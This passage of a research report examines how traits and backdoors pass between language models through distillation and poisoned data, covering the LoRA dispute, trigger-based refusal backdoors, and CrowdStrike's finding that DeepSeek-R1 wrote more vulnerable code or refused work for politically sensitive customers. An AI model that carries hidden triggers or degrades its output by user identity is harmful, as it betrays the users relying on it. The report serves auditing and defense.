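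The teacher's probabilities explain much of this transfer. The researchers had removed text about animals, but at every position the teacher still assigned a probability to the word "bear", and the student learned from it. When they used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and left animal names out of the calculation, transfer within the same model fell sharply but did not disappear. Almost no transfer remained from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to the 410-million-parameter one.

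### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the training shortcut Zhong used to pass on Claude's name. LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to a large matrix of frozen weights. The rank is the width of the thin matrices, and a low rank limits the change to a few directions. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

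With 10,000 number sequences, Nief and colleagues found that transfer rose and then fell as the rank increased. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and one for eagles at rank 64. They saw no transfer with full fine-tuning, and neither did Blank and colleagues. These results are not enough to conclude that a company that trains all of a model's weights can ignore the problem.

Feng and colleagues trace both findings to the choice of settings. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When the rate was chosen separately for each rank, the rise disappeared and the lowest ranks transferred most. Full fine-tuning had failed because there was too little data. The 87% and 3% from their replication are the results for rank 1 and full fine-tuning with 25,800 sequences. With 500,000 sequences, the preference for cats passed strongly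 at every rank and with full fine-tuning. Repeating a small dataset many times did not have the same effect as adding new sequences.

Transfer does not require a low rank either. At rank 128, a student trained on 10,000 sequences never named cats, but it did so in 78% of answers when a penalty kept its weight changes small. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with a lot of freedom can fit each sequence separately, while a restricted one has to find a simple change that accounts for all of them, such as a preference for cats. Tang and colleagues independently observed transfer with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent in a small Pythia model.

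The title's claim is therefore wrong, but the effect depends strongly on how a developer trains the model. Feng and colleagues also chose the learning rate that produced the strongest preference at each rank, which no ordinary developer would do. When they instead chose the rate that made the model best at predicting new sequences from the teacher, the preferences for owls and dogs hardly passed at any rank, while those for cats and dolphins still passed at low ranks.

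This criticism doesn't affect another finding from Nief and colleagues. They trained a student with Qwen's default system prompt, and it named wolves in 50.4% of answers when they tested it with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. The original model's rate was 8.9%. Feng and colleagues kept the default prompt in both training and testing, so their results don't contradict this. Researchers who test for a false name usually remove the system prompt so that it doesn't mislead them, but removing it could hide a trait that depends on the prompt.

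The dispute also affects how to interpret two earlier experiments, Zhong's transfer of names and Conmy's transfer of denials about China. Both used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and Conmy used a high learning rate. Their data was ordinary text, but Feng and colleagues found that hidden preferences in filtered text also passed more strongly with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. A company that trains all the weights on the same number of answers might therefore see a smaller effect than Zhong or Conmy did.

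### Ordinary text crosses between families

Preferences pass between unrelated models much more easily in sentences than in numbers. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, had Google's Gemma 3 answer everyday requests briefly while favouring one subject, such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan. They removed answers that referred to the subject and trained a range of models on the rest, including some from other developers. Then they asked questions such as which religion or which president was the student's favourite:

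| Student | Named Reagan | Named Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B | 96% | 12% |

Students trained on neutral answers from the same teacher never named either. The preference for Reagan affected the Gemma student least, although it was the student most closely related to the teacher, so this kind of transfer evidently doesn't depend on shared weights.

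A more likely explanation is that the text still contained hints of the trait. The filter for a teacher favouring the United Kingdom caught a list of things people forget for a party, which included "bin liners". The list was not about the United Kingdom, but an American would have written "trash bags". A filter that has to judge tens of thousands of such answers will miss some.

Feng and colleagues looked for such leftovers in the published data on Catholicism. About one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". A newer model used as the filter rejected about half of a sample of those answers, but only 2% of the others. When the researchers generated new data and filtered it with the newer model, students named Catholicism about half as often at the lowest rank, and the reduction was larger at rank 256. This single run indicates that faint traces of meaning account for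 much of the preference, but it does not establish whether the rest comes from traces that the newer model also missed. Casademunt and Conmy reached a similar conclusion about this data. Their conclusion fits the early signs that Conmy's Llama student learned its denials from general political text.

Traits can transfer between model families even when no teacher model writes the training data. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) selected subsets of existing collections of preferred and rejected answers. Models trained on these subsets came to prefer a particular animal, took on a different persona, or replied in a language that did not appear in the data. The same subsets worked on models with different architectures.

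Their explanation is that almost any training example makes almost any behaviour very slightly more or less likely. In an ordinary dataset these tiny effects mostly cancel out, but in one where most of them point the same way, they add up. No single example looks suspicious, because each has so little effect by itself. This explanation assumes that the models learned similar associations from similar text, not that they have the same weights.

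*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reproduced the effect with a different trait, a tendency to flatter the user. Several student models flattered users more after training on a selected part of a public dataset than after training on a random part. In both studies the researchers deliberately selected the examples, so the results don't show how often the effect occurs by accident. It could occur whenever a developer uses one model to choose another's training data, if the first model's leanings affect which examples it keeps.

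## What unplanned inheritance shows about deliberately hidden payloads

Moonshot presumably never wanted Kimi K3 to call itself Claude. But if a trait can pass between models by accident, an adversary who controls a popular teacher model might deliberately hide a harmful behaviour in it, which other developers would then spread by distilling the model. The usual example of a hidden payload is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a rare word. A backdoored coding model could, for instance, write secure code for everyone except one government's contractors.

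The argument that this could happen has four steps:

1. Student models acquire traits that their developers did not choose.
2. Some of these traits leave no trace in the training data that a reader could recognise.
3. Some escape ordinary tests and survive later training.
4. An adversary who controls a teacher could therefore plant a harmful behaviour in its students.

### The evidence for each step

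Students clearly do acquire unchosen traits, as the names and denials that passed through Zhong's and Conmy's filtered data show.

A trait can also pass from teacher to student without a readable trace, as the preference for owls did through lists of numbers. But this happens reliably only when both models start from the same weights. Between unrelated models, the effect was weak in lists of numbers. It was stronger in ordinary sentences, but that may have depended on hints that a filter missed.

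The evidence on tests and later training is mixed. Perplexity's retrained Llama student passed the company's own censorship test, but refusals returned in a compressed copy. Earlier work cited in *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found that deliberately planted backdoors can persist through safety training. But Casademunt and colleagues weakened censorship in two Qwen3 models just by fine-tuning them on everyday instructions.

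Concluding that a deliberately hidden payload could spread the same way is an extrapolation, because the evidence comes from different traits. Claude's name passed to models from several developers, but anyone can detect it by asking. The preference for owls left no visible trace, but it mostly stayed within one model family. A useful payload would have to spread across developers, stay hidden and do harm.

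### Whether a trigger survives distillation

Researchers have begun to test the last step directly. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained a Qwen teacher and a Gemma teacher to refuse any request that contained a trigger. They then distilled both teachers on everyday requests, without giving the students any examples of the backdoor. Afterwards they measured how often the students refused requests that did contain the trigger:

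| Student | Before distillation | After training on the teacher's written answers | After training on the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

The teachers refused at least 99% of the time. Students trained on the teachers' written answers learned almost none of this refusal, even Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, which were the same models as their teachers before the backdoor training.

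Knowledge of a test passed to the student much more easily than a backdoor did. Mansurov and colleagues trained other teachers on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. When Qwen3-0.6B learned from such a teacher's answers to everyday requests, its score on new ARC questions rose from 50.0% to 57.3%. It scored 49.2% after learning from a teacher without that training. In the researchers' explanation, learning a subject shifts a teacher's probabilities in many contexts, whereas a backdoor changes almost nothing until the trigger appears.

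If they are right, an attacker who hides a payload also makes it harder to pass on. A payload that rarely affects the teacher's answers is hard for an auditor to notice, but it also gives a student very little to learn from.

An attacker could try to avoid this problem by choosing the trigger carefully. According to *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), existing backdoors do not reliably survive distillation, but one designed to survive it can. The rates in the table come from a backdoor designed this way, and it still needed the teacher's probabilities to transfer. A teacher with open weights is therefore riskier in this respect than a closed one, which usually gives developers only its text.

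The attacker could also get the trigger into the training data. Sumit and colleagues put a two-letter trigger into 150 of 3,000 training prompts and let teachers with a backdoor answer them. They also trained students without any teacher, on human answers to the ordinary prompts and a fixed refusal for the 150. To check that a student responded to this trigger in particular, they subtracted its average refusal rate for six other meaningless strings from its refusal rate for the trigger. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, the results were:

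| Student | With the teacher | Without a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from the 150 examples, and the teacher added almost nothing. Only the small Qwen student needed the teacher to learn it. A tester who compared each student only with the teacher would have concluded that all three had inherited the backdoor.

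An attacker may therefore not need to control a teacher. War on the Rocks describes research by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters. Slipping a few hundred documents into a dataset may well be easier than building a teacher that other companies want to copy.

Both distillation experiments used a harmless refusal as the payload. The closest evidence for a harmful trait is Tang and Yen's study, in which a teacher's willingness to put people at risk passed to other model families through correct answers to science questions. But that trait affected the students' choices all the time, so an ordinary safety test could find it. None of these experiments shows that clean text can pass a harmful, trigger-dependent behaviour to an unrelated student.

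### How a payload differs from a false name

Testers can detect a false name by asking the model its name, and they can start testing for political censorship with archives of censored articles. They have no such archive for a secret trigger, which could be a word, a date, a programming library or a description of the user.

An attacker could also try many behaviours on test student models and release only those that survive filtering, retraining and compression. Nobody selected false names or censorship in this way. Ordinary fine-tuning weakens Qwen's censorship, but that is little evidence that it would weaken a payload built to withstand it. Accidental traits may also make the danger look greater than it is, because names and political leanings affect many of a teacher's answers, and a payload that rarely appears would be harder to pass on.

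Defenders of the argument can reply that fixed tests missed even these conspicuous traits. R1 1776 passed a large test in English but recited official positions in Chinese, and direct questions to the 70-billion-parameter R1 student revealed none of its political refusals. The tests missed these traits even though the testers already suspected censorship and knew the likely subjects.

The reply shows that passing a fixed test is weak evidence that a model has no payload, but it doesn't make a planted payload more likely. Outsiders also found the censorship the test missed fairly easily, by changing the language or the way they questioned the model, but the same kind of search would be much less useful against an arbitrary trigger.

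### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

The best-known evidence of something like a trigger in a Chinese model comes from the American security company CrowdStrike. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of the full DeepSeek-R1, run from the open weights to exclude any filter. The researchers tested R1 on 50 programming tasks and changed only the system prompt, which described the customer in 121 different ways. They collected five answers for each combination. A language model rated the security of the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also rated.

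When CrowdStrike asked R1 for code without describing the customer, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. The rate rose to 27.2% when CrowdStrike added that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the starting rate. The absolute increase is about eight percentage points.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. In a follow-up, the researchers asked it for a community website for Uyghurs, with several sensitive terms in the prompt. Every version had severe flaws. One looked finished but let anyone open the administrator's page. The flaws in a website for football fans were much milder.

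The Tibet result is not very strong by itself. Each description has only 250 answers, so the difference from the baseline is a little over two standard errors, and about six of 120 descriptions would pass the usual significance test by chance. CrowdStrike also found significant effects for mentions of Falun Gong and Uyghurs. So many politically sensitive terms would be unlikely to show significant effects by chance, but CrowdStrike doesn't mention correcting for the number of comparisons.

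CrowdStrike also did not show that anyone intended the effect. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the party line taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association also made its code worse. If so, the effect would be another unplanned trait.

CrowdStrike also tested a student of R1, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and says the results were largely the same and often more extreme. If so, a harmful behaviour that depends on particular words passed from teacher to student through written answers. This almost never happened in the experiments by Mansurov and colleagues, but DeepSeek's training set was far larger and may have included answers about the sensitive subjects themselves. CrowdStrike published no figures for the student and no comparison with its Llama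 base, so it is unknown how much of the behaviour the student inherited.

Later studies of other models conflict on whether the customer's identity matters. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compared four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt said that the code was for a US government agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose by much less, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Booz Allen saw no backdoors and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose.

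These figures come from a small sample. According to Booz Allen's technical appendix, the company scored only 1,016 of 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities, mainly because of refusals. Spread evenly over five models and 27 descriptions of the customer, that would be fewer than eight runs for each combination of model and description. Booz Allen, a large government contractor, sells the testing it recommends and wants Chinese models banned from government work.

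Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SecDrift*, found no such effect. They asked six models for code, both in neutral terms and for eight sectors, including government and defence. Automated scanners flagged 14.0% of the neutral programs and 11.4% of the sector-specific ones, a difference that could easily be chance, and no sector stood out. The choice of model mattered more. However, the scanners missed many flaws. A manual check found that 24 of 90 unflagged programs were vulnerable. The study also left out politically sensitive groups and regions, so it contradicts Booz Allen's general claim more than CrowdStrike's.

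### Official fears of backdoors

In an early official warning about DeepSeek, the House Select Committee on China (2025) accused the company in April 2025 of sending Americans' data to China, manipulating information to suit the Communist Party and training on material taken from American models. Semafor reported that by July 2026 officials also feared that Chinese models contained hidden backdoors that could leak users' information. It added that nobody had ever established this with solid evidence.

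The US government has acted without waiting for such evidence. SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports that in October the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. The instruction also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek". It could be hard to apply to distilled models, because a student may have a different name and weights from its teacher, and no public record linking the two.

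In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee published the results of a seven-month investigation. They warn that companies can adapt and rename a Chinese model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They also found that the behaviour and security of these models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the 12 recommendations, including a standard for model provenance, an "AI bill of materials" and systematic testing.

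The public evidence supports that finding about evaluations, but it does not show that a Chinese developer has planted a backdoor. The committees also received classified briefings and wrote a classified annex, which outsiders can't assess.

### A check for buyers and builders

The experiments suggest a practical procedure:

1. Record the model's lineage, including its base, its teachers, the source of its training data, and any later training or compression.
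2. When distilling from a teacher you don't fully trust, start from an unrelated base and train on written answers instead of probabilities.
3. Give the teacher, student and base the same matched prompts, and include a control student that learned from the same prompts without the teacher.
4. Search for problem subjects that nobody chose in advance, in every language the model will use.
5. Repeat the tests on the exact copy that users will receive, after compression and with its real system prompt.

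A record of lineage is necessary because what a model outputs about its origin is unreliable. Builders can write this record while developing the model, but buyers have to ask for it. A buyer who gets no answer can still do the last two steps, but can't tell where a trait came from.

An unrelated base model protects mainly against traits that pass through meaningless data, and much less against traits that pass through ordinary text. Builders should also check whether two models are unrelated, since models with different names may come from the same earlier version.

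Matched prompts should differ in only one detail, such as the customer's location. If testers suspect a trigger, they should try it in several positions. The Gemma teachers in Sumit and colleagues' study responded to their trigger anywhere in the prompt, but the students responded only when it came at the end, so a tester who put it in the middle would have wrongly cleared the students. Similar strings are also worth trying, because some models refused after almost any unusual ending.

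Booz Allen says that most companies run each test prompt only once before accepting a model, which can't reveal a change in an average. A tester needs about 400 answers under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2%. Anyone who tries many descriptions of the customer should repeat the suspicious ones on new tasks, to rule out those that stood out by chance.

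Rager and colleagues' audit for refusals is a good start for the open search, but testers need to judge other behaviour separately, including the accuracy of answers and the security of code.

### What a clean result cannot rule out

A model can pass all of these checks and still contain a payload with a rare trigger. Suppose a payload activates on one request in a million (an invented figure). A test with 10,000 randomly chosen requests has about a 1% chance of including a request that activates it, while a service that handles ten million requests a day will receive about ten such requests daily. Searching for likely triggers improves the odds only if the tester thinks of the right kind.

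Comparing a student with its base also can't reveal a payload that was already in the base, because both models would behave the same way. Using an unrelated base from a developer the buyer trusts makes such a payload less likely, but the buyer needs a reason for that trust other than the comparison.
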